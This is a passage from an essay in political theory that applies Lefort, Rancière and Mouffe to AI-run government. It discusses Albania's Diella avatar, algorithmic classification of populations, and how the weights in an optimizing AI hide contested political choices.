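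Legally, Diella is not a minister. Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, according to DW's *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* President Bajram Begaj left Diella out of the decree that appointed the sixteen ministers. His earlier decree of 12 September, which appointed Rama as prime minister, made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. When reporters asked Begaj whether this broke the constitution, he avoided calling the role a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025). AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was "not really part of the government".

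In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Diella's case, it is legally Rama.

The opposition objected at once. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's members of parliament, called Diella's status unconstitutional, and that the party's leader, Sali Berisha, said it would take the president's decree to the Constitutional Court. On 18 September Rama had Diella address parliament as an avatar on the chamber's screens. In its speech it said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." The session broke up within minutes as members shouted, banged on their desks and walked out, according to DW. Some of this anger was about the recent election, whose result the opposition disputed, but Fortune (2025) reports that opposition members also suspected the government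 would use the program to hide corruption.

Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the investigation was still open on Diella's first anniversary. Rama nevertheless defended the project at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, saying he had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

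It is not clear that Diella has decided anything. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there is no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. The news site Charter 97 (2026), however, cites analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who found that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That finding is hard to reconcile with an IntelliNews report eight months later, which said Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Unless the government shows which tenders the system has assessed, it seems safer to share Semanaj's doubt.

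So no machine has occupied the place of power in Albania. The man responsible for Diella can lose his office. Power, law and knowledge have also stayed at least partly separate, since prosecutors pursued an agency under the prime minister's direct authority and outside experts disputed what the agency's product could do.

Lefort's theory is more useful for understanding what Rama gained from the avatar. He was an elected politician who used a machine's reputation for impartiality while keeping control of the machine. Diella's speeches included the claim that it had "no personal ambitions or interests", which is almost exactly the defender's argument for a machine that embodies no one. Even if that was true of the software, it was not true of the people who built and ran it, and the accusations against AKSHI are about those people's interests.

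The Lowy Institute reports a worry that politicians elsewhere in the Balkans will use such avatars as scapegoats, and repeats a joke that they will "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. The Albanian decree makes that harder because it names a person. In October 2026 student protesters were demanding Rama's resignation, according to Koha Jonë's *Dy ndryshime në qeveri këtë të mërkurë* (2026). Whether or not their grievances involved Diella, they could direct their demand at someone able to resign.

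### Wealth, bureaucracy and the missing test

A common objection to Lefort is that the empty place is a fiction, because the rich or the bureaucracy rule no matter who wins the election. If a mining company pays for every candidate's campaign, the office may change hands while the company gets what it wants from each winner. Lefort conceded many of the facts, writing that minorities have constantly used democratic institutions to keep power, knowledge and rights for themselves, and that anonymous power has helped bureaucracies to grow. A Political Theology Network essay on his work argues that he nevertheless describes power so impersonally that nobody can ask who benefits from it. The essay also calls for an analysis of capitalism and asks whether democracy in one country depends on its absence in another.

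Marchart replies that critics who call democracy "merely formal" misunderstand elections. In his view, elections mainly display conflict and show that nobody can hold the place of power permanently, and distributing real power was never their main purpose. This reply protects the theory but has a serious drawback, because the company's hold over the candidates would then be no evidence against the claim that the place is empty.

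Lefort's own essays contain a better reply. He argued that movements for a just state or for the emancipation of the people kept democratic societies from freezing into their existing order. Residents who believe that power belongs to no one can accuse the company of taking something it has no right to, a complaint that a king's subjects did not have against him. Wealth also plays a part in Lefort's account of how democracies collapse. Once power seems to serve private appetites, people start to look for a leader who will make society whole. The company's influence therefore matters a great deal, because it wears away the belief that the place of power is empty. An AI that citizens came to regard as its developer's tool could do the same damage.

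A more serious problem is the lack of a test for whether someone has filled the place of power. A single ruling party is an easy case, but many arrangements fall between a one-party state and a parliament that changes hands, such as a central bank that sets interest rates independently or a constitutional court that voters cannot overrule. Lefort wrote that the gap between power as a symbol and power as people exercise it is at work in a democracy but is not visible and cannot be studied as an object, so he would probably have refused to supply a measure.

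Lefort's essays do suggest some rough questions. Can those who hold power lose it in a contest? Can a court rule against them? Can outsiders show that they have the facts wrong? Can citizens publicly dispute the ends they pursue? Rama's government passes at least the court test, judging by the prosecutors' case against AKSHI. An optimizer that ruled permanently and judged the legality of its own orders could not lose power in a contest or be overruled by a court.

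The answers can conflict. A central bank's governors do not face the voters, but economists criticize them freely and parliament can usually rewrite their mandate. Conversely, voters might be able to dismiss an AI government every four years, but no court could overrule it in between. Lefort's theory does not settle whether the elections would make up for the loss of the courts, so two people who accepted his theory could still disagree about whether that country was a democracy.

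## Rancière: who is counted, and AI administration as a complete count

Lefort asked whether anyone could claim power permanently. Jacques Rancière asked a more basic question: what entitles anyone to rule anyone else? He answered it in *Disagreement* and, more briefly, in "Ten Theses on Politics", which Steven Corcoran translated for Rancière's collection *Dissensus* (2010).

### Seven titles to rule

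The essay draws on the third book of Plato's *Laws*, which R. G. Bury translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1926). An Athenian in the dialogue lists seven titles to rule. The first five are those of parents over children, the noble over the ignoble, the old over the young, masters over slaves, and the strong over the weak. The sixth is knowledge, which he considers the most important. He says the wise should lead and people without understanding should follow. The seventh is the drawing of lots, which he attributes to "Heaven's favour and good-luck".

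Rancière thought the lot was unlike the other titles to rule on the list. Birth, age, strength and wisdom are qualities that rulers have before they take office and that their subjects lack. Someone chosen by lot has no such quality, and before the draw had no better claim to rule than the people who lost. The Athenians filled most of their offices by lot. Rancière concluded that the lot is not a title, and that democracy is rule by people who have no title to rule.

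Plato probably valued the lot more than this reading suggests. A little later, his Athenian praises Sparta for restraining its kings with magistrates called ephors, whose power was "not far removed from government by lot". Plato seems to have seen the lot as one ingredient of a good constitution, and the idea that it cancels all the other titles is Rancière's own.

Rule by the best predictor would be a very pure form of rule by knowledge. Human experts usually owe their positions partly to family, money or age, whereas an AI that forecast better than any ministry could hold its position because of its forecasts alone. Plato might still have rejected it. Shortly before the list, his Athenian bars from office anyone whose desires conflict with their judgment, even if they are "expert calculators", and prefers people of sound mind even if they cannot spell. Wisdom in this sense includes loving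 the right things, which a predictor does not supply.

Rancière would have rejected even a wise ruler's claim to a right to rule. Dillon quotes Rancière's central argument in *The Polemical Politics of Jacques Rancière*. Some people command and others obey, but to obey an order you have to understand it and understand that you must obey it. Anyone who can do that is already the equal of the person giving the order, so inequality depends on an equality that it denies.

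The last step of Rancière's argument is the weakest. A nurse's ability to follow a surgeon's instructions shows that she could take part in a discussion of the operation, but not that she could perform it correctly. The argument therefore gives more support to people's claim to be heard than to the claim that nobody knows best. That may be enough for his purposes, since he never said that everyone forecasts equally well.

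AI raises a difficulty Rancière did not consider, because an administration can act without giving orders. If a grazing permit never arrives, or the gate to a pasture does not open, nobody has had to understand an order. Rancière's argument applies to rulers who have to talk to the people they rule, and an automated administration might seldom need to.

### Two ways of counting

In the seventh thesis, Rancière distinguishes two ways to count a community. The first counts only its actual groups, which differ by birth, occupation, location and interests, and which add up to the whole with nothing left over. He calls this way of counting "police", a term that refers to much more than police forces and would also cover a kindly welfare office. The second, which he calls "politics", adds "the part of those who have no part". These are people whom the first count omits, or includes only as inferiors,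 and who claim to speak for the whole community because they are equal to everyone else in it. Officials could not find this part and list it as another group, because it exists only while people are making the claim.

Police in this sense also affects perception. Rancière wrote of a *partage du sensible*, a partition of what people can see and hear. (*Partage* means both sharing and dividing.) His main example comes from Aristotle, who held that animals have a voice to express pleasure and pain, while human beings have speech to discuss what is just. Aristotle added that a slave understands reason without possessing it. Rancière saw that this makes it disputable who has speech, since somebody has to decide whose sounds count as speech.

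The plebeians, the common people of early Rome, faced that decision when they left the city in a quarrel over debt and withdrew to a hill. The historian Livy tells the story, but Rancière used an 1829 retelling by the French writer Pierre-Simon Ballanche, in which the hill is the Aventine. The stricter patricians see no point in negotiating because they think plebeians only make noise. The plebeians respond by acting as patricians do, choosing representatives, consulting oracles and giving themselves names. The senate sends Menenius Agrippa, who tells them a fable in which the limbs of a body refuse to feed the belly and grow weak themselves. They listen politely and then ask for a treaty. Menenius had tried to persuade them that they belonged at the bottom, and in doing so had treated them as people who could follow an argument. The senators eventually conclude that they will have to talk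 to the plebeians, because the plebeians can speak.

In an ordinary clash of interests, both sides would have accepted the plebeians as a party to the dispute and disagreed only about the interest rate, so a mediator could have split the difference. But this dispute was also about whether the plebeians were speaking or just making noise, which left no halfway point. They had to argue about their debts and, at the same time, create a situation in which their words would count as an argument. This is what Rancière meant by "dissensus". Corcoran's introduction to *Dissensus* distinguishes it from Schmitt's enmity, because friends and enemies already know which side they belong to, whereas dissensus upsets the assignment of people to groups.

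### Consensus and the complete count

In the tenth thesis, Rancière defined consensus as the reduction of politics to police, rather than in the usual sense of agreement after discussion. According to Corcoran, governments do this by replacing the people with the population, a set of groups that statisticians can measure, and by leaving politicians and experts to choose among the few options that the facts appear to allow. The groups can still argue fiercely about their shares, but nobody can dispute the count itself, because everyone already appears in it. Rancière had made the same complaint about opinion polls in *Disagreement*. The percentages in a poll add up to a hundred, and the public seems to be fully present.

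A model that classifies everyone from data would produce a count of this kind. In k-means, a common method, an analyst chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centre points among the records. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Everyone ends up in exactly one group, however badly they fit. A herder whose record resembles nobody else's might be grouped with seasonal farm workers. There is no remainder because the method assigns everyone, so its absence is not evidence about the population. Some other methods leave outliers unassigned, including DBSCAN, one of the best known, which labels them "noise", a technical term unrelated to Rancière's use of the word.

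There may also be more than one complete count of the same population. *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (2026), which draws on Rancière to study how AI models perceive 301 works of art, found that implicit political orderings emerge in the models and vary with architecture and training data. If that holds for models of people, two ministries using different models could each classify everyone in a region but divide the population into different parts.

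Amoore (2022) argues in *Machine learning political orders* that machine learning changes how officials sort people, as well as how fast they do it. In older systems an expert wrote the rules, for example that anyone with an income below one figure and savings below another is a high credit risk. A critic who obtained such a rule could object to it. A neural network instead derives its own groupings from examples. Its designers begin with the result they want, such as a cap on immigration, and adjust the model's weights until its output comes close. Amoore worries that the purpose of a border is then treated as a matter of settings and is no longer open to question.

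One of her cases is a tool the British Home Office used to sort visa applicants into high, medium and low risk. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it because it used nationality as an input, and the Home Office removed that input. Amoore argues that removing one input does not fix a system that learns, because the system can still pick out much the same group of suspects by weighting travel, family relationships or time spent abroad.

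This matters for Rancière's theory because he thought people become political subjects by taking a name the police order already uses and turning it into a dispute. In 1832 a French magistrate asked the revolutionary Auguste Blanqui for his profession, and Blanqui answered "proletarian". When the magistrate objected that this was not a profession, Blanqui replied that it was the profession of thirty million Frenchmen who lived by their labour and had no political rights. Visa applicants whom a model has grouped together have no such name. They have probably never met, they do not know that the model groups them, and the group may change with the next batch of data. This seems the most serious difference between machine classification and the orders Rancière described.

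Amoore goes further, suspecting that even a public protest becomes more data for the model. Her own cases are evidence against the bleakest version of this view. Campaigners got nationality removed from the visa tool. Bridges, whom South Wales Police had subjected to facial recognition at a protest and while he was Christmas shopping, won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. In both disputes, officials had to answer objections, and judges could compel them to. Losing those officials and judges would make it harder to object than any weight a model learns.

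### A column for the herders

In the mine example, the AI kept the mine open by 60 points to 54 when jobs had a weight of 0.6, and no dataset included the herders. An analyst who noticed the omission could add a column for grazing with a weight of 0.1 and reduce the other weights proportionally. If grazing scores 10 with the mine open and 90 with it closed, the totals become 55 and 57.6, and the AI closes the mine.

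The herders would have got what they wanted, but Rancière would say that no politics had taken place, because an analyst had only corrected the count. If they had walked into the council chamber instead, there would have been politics even if they lost the vote, because the councillors would have had to deal with them as people who could argue about what the region is for. Many herders would presumably still prefer the analyst's correction.

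Dillon explains why more data would not satisfy Rancière. Giving each part of a community its due would require a final account of the whole, and no such account exists. So people who dispute the count are not asking the same officials for a recount. This argument is too strong if applied to every miscount. If a clerk accidentally deleted three hundred names from a register, restoring them would correct the error. The argument is more convincing when people dispute the category itself. The herders might object to a grazing column because it allows the AI to trade their pasture for enough jobs, when their claim is that the land cannot be traded.

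The column would also record the wrong kind of thing. An optimizer that measured the herders' distress and subtracted it from the total would be recording pain, which Aristotle thought a voice could express without speech. But the claim that the company has no right to the land could be correct even if the herders felt no distress, so a measure of distress would not capture it. A language model could summarize that claim accurately and reply to it. But unless the claim could also change the objective function, the system would be using it as information about the herders and not as a reason to act differently.

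Public bodies that consult people about AI face a milder form of this problem. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines how three institutions turn participation into something they can administer, and what people giving testimony cannot express within official categories. AI tools that look for agreement have a related problem, because some groups never take part.

### The people before the king

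Rancière's disagreement with Lefort also rests on the claim that the uncounted can stand for everyone. Lefort traced the void at the centre of democracy to the modern loss of the king's body. Rancière replies in the fifth thesis that the people had a double body long before that loss. In Athens *demos* meant both the common people, who were one part of the city, and the city as a whole. The common people had neither wealth nor noble birth, only the freedom they shared with the rich and the noble, and on that basis they identified themselves with the entire community. For Rancière the void is the absence of any title to rule, and it does not depend on the death of a king.

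Rancière insisted on this because he wanted to free movements that speak for "the people" from the suspicion of totalitarianism. If democracy begins with the destruction of a sacred body, people will always be tempted to build a new one, and any such movement starts to look like an attempt to do so. He also disagreed with Lefort about how long democracy lasts. Lefort described a form of society that could endure for centuries, but in Rancière's sixth thesis, politics is an accident in the history of domination and may stop.

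Lefort could fairly have replied with his view that the Greeks already had a settled idea of who they were. The Athenian *demos* excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners, which greatly limits the void that Rancière found there. The two men also agree more than Rancière's criticism suggests. Dillon treats Rancière's argument as a reformulation of Lefort's empty place, because no group can fill or use up the freedom of the people either.

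Lefort and Rancière would still look for different faults in an AI government. If voters could dismiss it every four years and courts could overrule it, it would satisfy much of what Lefort asked for. Rancière would ask who was on the electoral roll, and whether someone who was not on it could make the others listen.

### Rare moments and lasting institutions

Rancière accepted that politics as he defined it happens rarely. Nearly everything that parliaments, courts and ministries do is what he calls police, including passing a law that gives millions of people health care. A brief factory occupation may count as politics even if it achieves nothing. This is an odd way to divide public life, and it can make Rancière seem uninterested in most of what citizens want from a government.

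Syndicate's *The Lessons of Ranciere* presents a reply by the theorist Samuel Chambers, who holds that politics always takes place inside a police order, so there is no pure politics to wait for. Its effect is to "renegotiate and reconfigure" that order. If Chambers is right, the rarity of politics matters less, because a short disruption can leave a lasting change. The question is then which institutions preserve such changes.

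Rancière said very little about that, and Olsen (2021) criticizes him for it in *Rancière's Two Theses on Politics*. Olsen reduces the theory to two claims, that every institution is unequal and that no institution can embody equality, and argues that together they encourage fatalism. Writing about the Paris tailors who set up and ran their own workshop during a strike in 1833, Rancière suggested that workers might not need to own their factories to be equal, and that showing they could run them might be enough.

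Olsen's best evidence is the Aventine story. The plebeians struggled for centuries and won a formal place in the Roman constitution, beginning with the tribunes, who could protect them from the magistrates. Rancière followed Ballanche's version and left out these gains. A plebeian pursued by a creditor the following year would have had more use for a tribune than for the memory of having been heard on the Aventine. Olsen is less convincing about fatalism, because he predicts how readers will behave without evidence that any of them gave up.

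Designers have still tried to use the theory. *Beyond the Digital Public Sphere* argues that ethically minded designers of social media implicitly follow Habermas, because they assume that they can encode democratic practice as procedures for valid discussion. It proposes Rancière's conception of politics as a "guiding attitude" for designers instead. Rancière probably can't offer them more than an attitude, because if an AI system had an official channel for interruptions, its designers would already have assigned interruption to its proper place.

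The theory also needs a way to recognize false claims to speak for the uncounted. Corcoran's examples of politics include the East German crowds who chanted "We are the people" against their own state. From 2014 the anti-Islam movement Pegida chanted the same words in Dresden. Rancière could answer that politics assumes the equality of anyone with anyone, and that Pegida denied Muslims that equality. The test is reasonable, but someone has to apply it, and the marchers would have disputed the result.

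### Whether better counting is an improvement

"There is a worse and a better police," Rancière wrote in *Disagreement*. He added that the better one is the one whose supposedly natural order people acting on the assumption of equality have most often disrupted. He also preferred the modern condition to that of the Scythian slaves, whose masters blinded them. That comparison seems to depend on how people fare as well as how often they have interrupted their rulers, so he was using two standards. An AI that counted people better could do well on one and badly on the other.

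Better counting often leaves people better off. If the herders were added to the health records, the region might send a doctor, and Rancière gives them no reason to turn the doctor away. But being counted could also make herders without legal title easier to find and evict. In the Bridges case, an expert testified that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and with people from ethnic minorities. Correcting those errors would spare some of them a wrongful match, but it would also make all of them easier to track.

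Accuracy has no value by the standard of interruption, and it could even do harm. Officials who work from a crude register know it has gaps, so they may believe a woman who says they have left her out, whereas officials with a model of the entire population can tell her she is already in it. But good records can also help people who object. Campaigners were able to challenge the British visa tool because they had identified nationality as one of its inputs. If an AI's operators published its categories and had to answer objections to them, the AI might be easier to interrupt than a ministry with closed files.

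An AI that counts better would therefore be a better police order by both standards only if people could still successfully dispute what it counts. Even then, Rancière would not have called it democracy, and the herders could accept the doctor and the grazing column and still walk into the council chamber.

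## Mouffe: turning enemies into adversaries

Rancière said little about what happens after uncounted people have made others listen. Even if the herders walk into the council chamber and the councillors hear them out, the herders and the mining company will still want the same land. Chantal Mouffe starts from conflicts like this one. She thinks reasoning cannot bring both sides to accept a solution, and she asks how they can keep fighting without trying to destroy each other.

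Mouffe states the theory most compactly in "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism", much of which criticizes Rawls and Habermas. She agrees with them that the aggregative account gives citizens too little reason to care about democracy, but she rejects their remedy. Habermas treats a consensus that excludes nobody as an ideal that real discussions can approach. Mouffe argues that such a consensus is impossible in principle, not just in practice.

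### Two failed fences

Rawls and Habermas each try to set apart a domain in which citizens can agree despite their different views of the good life. For Rawls it is justice, and for Habermas it is moral questions, which he thinks fair discussion can answer in ways that are valid for everyone.

Habermas and Rawls criticized each other in print in 1995, and Mouffe uses the exchange against both because she thinks each criticism is correct. Habermas objected that Rawls could not keep philosophy out of public life, because he had to take positions on rationality and truth to say what makes a citizen "reasonable". Rawls replied that Habermas could not rely on procedure alone, because anyone who designs a procedure has to consider what results it will produce.

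Mouffe finds the same pattern in Rawls's and Habermas's attempts to reconcile individual rights with rule by the people. Habermas complained that Rawls made self-government a mere means to private freedom, and Charles Larmore complained that Habermas made rights a means to self-government. Mouffe concludes that the two principles will always be in tension. A majority that votes to close a mine may override the owner's property rights, and a court that protects the owner overrides the majority. Democracies find temporary balances, and she thinks a theory that settled the balance permanently would end an argument that citizens ought to keep having.

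Mouffe still needs a reason why no domain could be free of conflict over values, because two failed attempts to set one apart do not show that every attempt must fail. She draws this reason from Wittgenstein and from her earlier work on power.

### Practices beneath the rules

Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that people who agree on the definition of a word still cannot communicate unless they also agree on how to apply it. He thought this agreement came from a shared "form of life" and not from argument. Mouffe extends the point to political procedures. Suppose speakers at a hearing on the mine must give relevant reasons. The rule does not specify whether a herder's story about his grandfather's grave is relevant. People who have sat through many hearings have learned from practice what the chair will accept. Herders who have never attended one will find the rule harder to satisfy, even if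 the chair applies it to everyone alike. Procedures therefore involve values, and Mouffe denies that any could be purely neutral.

She also uses Wittgenstein to argue that rational discussion depends on the particular ways of life that others treat as obstacles to it. Removing them all would leave people with no common words and no sense of what counts as a reason, so they could not discuss anything. Wittgenstein compared the search for such purity to stepping onto ice, where the lack of friction is ideal in one sense but makes walking impossible.

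This argument is convincing against anyone who wants citizens to reason from no standpoint at all, but less so against gradual improvement. A chair who learned to accept the story about the grave would run a fairer hearing without anyone having to give up a way of life.

### Hegemony

Mouffe wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985) with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau. They argued that power shapes which groups exist and what everyone takes for granted, as well as helping existing groups get what they want. As Aytac explains their reasoning in *On the limits of the political*, people can sort the world into categories in endlessly many ways, and no principle of reason determines which they should use. Any set of categories leaves others out, and the choice tends to reflect what powerful people prefer.

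Suppose a surveyor once recorded the herders' pasture as vacant land, which suited the people who wanted to mine it. A century later nobody remembers that anyone chose the word, and officials who call the land vacant believe they are reporting a fact. Laclau and Mouffe call this kind of order a hegemony. It rests on power and exclusion but seems natural or like common sense. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe calls the practices that sustain it "sedimented", meaning that they hide the political acts that began them.

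On this view, groups form in the same way, because people can define a "we" only by saying who is not part of it. A consensus that excluded nobody would create an "us" without a "them", which Mouffe regards as a contradiction. She therefore describes every real consensus as "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony".

A choir, though, distinguishes its members from everyone else without hostility. Mouffe can accept this, because she claims only that such distinctions may turn hostile under certain conditions. That claim is easy to accept, but it implies only that antagonism is a constant risk and leaves open how often it occurs.

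Fossen (2008) argues in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism* that the presence of power does not discredit a consensus either. Americans now agree that slavery is wrong, and neither the exclusion of slaveholders' claims nor the civil war it took to end slavery is a reason to regret that agreement. Objecting to a particular consensus requires a standard for telling legitimate exclusions from illegitimate ones. Fossen finds one implied in Mouffe's work, a commitment to emancipation, by which he means a permanent effort to expose and repair the harms that exclusion causes. Mouffe herself wants forms of power that are more compatible with democratic values, not the abolition of power.

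### The legitimate enemy

Mouffe calls the ever-present possibility of antagonism "the political". She argues that because nobody can remove it, democratic politics should change the form antagonism takes by turning enemies into adversaries. People want to destroy an enemy, whereas they fight an adversary's ideas but accept the adversary's right to defend them.

Mouffe calls the adversary "a legitimate enemy". Unlike a competitor, who wants to win under the existing arrangements, an adversary wants to replace one hegemony with another, so the winner changes the terms on which the loser has to live. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), a study that compares its own categories with Mouffe's, notes that what matters to her is whether people uphold the opponent's right to participate, however heated the discussion.

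Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what those principles mean and how to apply them. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus". A miners' union might argue that equality forbids a region to clean its air by eliminating the jobs of its poorest people. Asthma sufferers might reply that it also forbids making them breathe dust so that others can earn a wage. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, compares adversaries to chess players who have very different styles but accept the same rules. The comparison makes the consensus look firmer than it is, because chess players seldom disagree about what the rules mean.

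In Mouffe's view, no argument will settle such a disagreement, and compromises are only pauses in it. She compares changing sides to a conversion, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn did for scientists adopting a new paradigm. A miner who joined the campaign against the mine would probably lose friends and come to see himself differently. But many changes of mind are smaller. If the miner's daughter developed asthma, he might lower the weight he puts on jobs from 0.55 to 0.5 and remain a loyal union member. He would then favour closing the mine, because the decision flips at a weight of about 0.53.

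Mouffe also wants public life to make room for passions. She uses the word for shared feelings that lead people to identify with a "we" against a "they", not for individual emotions. She thinks people stay loyal to democracy more because of these identifications, and the practices that go with them, than because of arguments that its institutions are rational. She therefore argues that parties should offer real alternatives that people can care about. Where parties do not, she expects people to direct their passions toward causes that democratic institutions cannot manage. She later developed this prediction into an account of populism.

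Mouffe refers to institutions and "channels" for collective passions that could turn enemies into adversaries, but Jones finds no adequate explanation of why anyone would start using them. Even a game of chess requires both players to want to play, accept the other's right to play, and accept that they may lose. People with a recent history of violence may meet none of these conditions, so the theory could be hardest to apply in the societies that need it most.

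One possible explanation is that parties take turns in power. A party that expects to lose some elections has a reason to protect the losers. At first this would be only a truce of the kind Rawls called a modus vivendi, whereas Mouffe asks for real allegiance to liberty and equality. But after decades of truce, that allegiance might become a habit, which would fit her view that allegiance grows out of practice.

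### Schmitt, Connolly and Honig

Mouffe borrows much from Schmitt, including his remark that liberal thought swings between economics and ethics. She applies it to two accounts of democracy, the aggregative, which treats politics as a market, and the deliberative, which treats it as a branch of morality. She also agrees with him that liberal rights and popular rule conflict. Schmitt concluded that this conflict doomed liberal democracy, whereas Mouffe thinks much of democratic politics consists of citizens arguing over how to balance the two.

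In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, however, Mouffe keeps Schmitt's term "enemy" for people who reject the conflictual consensus and therefore cannot take part in the struggle between adversaries. Jones reports that Mouffe said in a 2011 lecture that a democracy ought to exclude these people, but that she left unclear whether they would lose their rights as citizens or only have their views kept out.

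William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, two other agonistic theorists, are more hopeful than Mouffe about how far people can overcome hostility. Connolly argues that people's sense of who they are depends on others who differ from them, and that they tend to resent this dependence. He thinks they can learn to resist the resentment and treat opponents with "agonistic respect". A miner might come to see that his pride in hard underground work depends partly on a contrast with herders, and dislike them less. Mouffe, who holds that people can tame antagonism but never eliminate it, objects in a footnote that Connolly and Honig leave open the possibility that the political could become fully consistent with the ethical.

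If Connolly is right, citizens could do much of what is needed by working on themselves, and a patient AI tutor might help them. On Mouffe's view, a region of considerate people would still need parties, elections and an opposition, because being considerate would not end their conflict over the land.

### From persistent disagreement to no rational answer

Everything Mouffe says about consensus depends on a step from an empirical claim to a theoretical one. Fossen separates the empirical claim, that people disagree about the principles that should govern society, from the theoretical claim, that reason cannot sanction any consensus on them. Rawls accepts the empirical claim. Only the theoretical one conflicts with his view, and it is much harder to support. Aytac shows how strong Mouffe's version of the theoretical claim is by quoting her 2013 reference to "conflicts for which no rational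 solution could ever exist".

The strength of the claim matters for government by AI. If people disagree about the mine only because they are biased, tired or badly informed, a better reasoner, perhaps an AI, might find an answer they would all accept on reflection. But if no rational answer exists, no AI could find one, however capable.

Persistence alone cannot establish the stronger claim, because people can disagree indefinitely even when the evidence favours one side. Aytac's example is the belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Scientists widely agree that there is no evidence for the link, but the dispute has gone on for years and has divided people by party and group identity. Aytac objects that Mouffe has no good way to exclude such claims from legitimate politics, because people who deny the science are usually not disputing the meaning of liberty or equality.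 He suggests that she could find one in Wittgenstein, whose account of rules allows a community to say that someone is using a concept incorrectly.

Wittgenstein's remark that reasons come to an end gives Mouffe better support. If a herder says that the land holds his ancestors and a mining company replies that it holds copper, neither may have any further reason that the other would recognize as one. But miners and asthma sufferers in the same town share a language, schools and often families. Their reasons must also come to an end, but the final ones may well be reasons they share.

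A decision can have a rational answer even when people disagree about ends. Suppose residents disagree about the weight on jobs, but all of them put it between 0.55 and 0.7. Every weight in that range keeps the mine open, so they can keep disagreeing about the weight and still agree about the mine. Or suppose engineers invent a filter that preserves all the mine's jobs and makes the air as healthy as closing the mine would. Anyone who gives both goals some weight should then choose the filter.

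Mouffe answers such cases by allowing that some conflicts are not antagonistic and reserving "properly political" for those in which the alternatives are "undecidable from a strictly rational point of view". This protects the claim but makes it nearly true by definition, because any conflict that turned out to have a rational answer would not count as properly political. The definition does not establish how many real conflicts are political in this sense, or whether the mine is one of them.

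Her argument from power can also be read in two ways, and Fossen finds that agonists do not always make clear which they intend. The stronger reading is that every appeal to reason is an expression of power. That would include Mouffe's own arguments, and Knops (2012) sees a contradiction in her claim that a universal rational consensus is impossible in principle. The weaker reading is that power always influences what people count as reasonable, but reasons still have some force. Fossen thinks the weaker reading may be enough to show that claims to reason in politics should stay open to challenge.

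The weaker reading is probably all that a critic of AI rule needs. It allows that an AI might one day produce an excellent argument for a jobs weight of 0.55. But the AI could then put that argument to the residents and let them vote, so the argument's quality would not explain why the AI needed authority to impose the result.

### Weights as hegemony

In *Why a populist Left should rally around a green democratic transformation*, an openDemocracy essay on the politics of the pandemic, Mouffe calls "solutionism", Evgeny Morozov's name for the Silicon Valley belief in technological fixes, "a technological version of the post-political conception". She warns that it makes people more willing to accept authoritarian rule through technology. In *On the Political, Public Space and the Possibility of a Critical Architecture*, she argues that political decisions are choices between conflicting alternatives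 and cannot be reduced to technical issues for experts.

The weights in an optimizing AI closely fit Mouffe's idea of hegemony. The effect of weighting jobs and health equally depends on how the analysts scaled the two scores, though equal weights look fair, or like no choice at all. A government that announced "equal weights" would be presenting one view of how the region should live as common sense.

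Weights that an AI learned from past decisions would fit even better. Suppose the region's archives contain fifty years of mining permits, most of them from a period when the company chose the councillors. An AI trained on the archives would infer that jobs deserve a high weight. That weight would reflect the company's old victories, but engineers could sincerely describe it as something they had found in the records.

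Suppose the AI closes the mine and a miner wants to fight the decision. If councillors had closed it, he would know their names and their party, and could campaign for another party with a different idea of the region's future. With the AI, the operator can say that she did not choose closure, the engineer that he only built what the ministry ordered, and the minister that the model found the best policy. Mouffe holds that anyone who ends a deliberation excludes other possibilities and should never escape responsibility for that by citing general rules or principles. A minister who cites the model's score is escaping responsibility in this way. He would come closer to meeting Mouffe's demand if he said that he chose a weight of 0.5 and knew how it would harm the miners.

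The miner also has no rival project to join. The union and the asthma sufferers had different ideas of what equality requires, and people could gather around either. An objective function might represent the same positions as settings of 0.6 and 0.5, and it is hard to feel much loyalty to one setting over another when they differ by only 0.1.

That can change, though. Nineteenth-century workers marched for the eight-hour day, and people could presumably march for a jobs weight of 0.6 if they had some chance of winning it. They could also treat the officials and developers behind the AI as their opponents. So people lack an opponent and a rival project less because the goals are numbers than because the arrangement gives nobody a way to defeat those who set them.

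*Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that government by algorithm suppresses contestation even more than the Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign whom Thomas Hobbes wanted people to obey for the sake of peace. Hobbes's subjects at least knew whose commands they were obeying, while the miner may not.

### Disputed ends, hidden decisions and lost practice

Mouffe's theory supports three objections to the AI, and each calls for a different remedy. The first is that the weights settle which ends to pursue, though citizens dispute them. The second is that officials hide this choice by presenting it as a calculation. The third is that citizens lose the practice of facing one another as adversaries.

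If the government published the weights and admitted that someone chose them, it would no longer be hiding the choice, but the miners still could not change the weights. Suppose it also asks every adult each year, on a private form, how much weight jobs should have, and gives the AI the median answer. Citizens then settle the disputed goal themselves and can reopen it every year. If everyone prefers weights closer to their own, the median would beat any other weight in a majority vote, so the form could produce the same result as a referendum.

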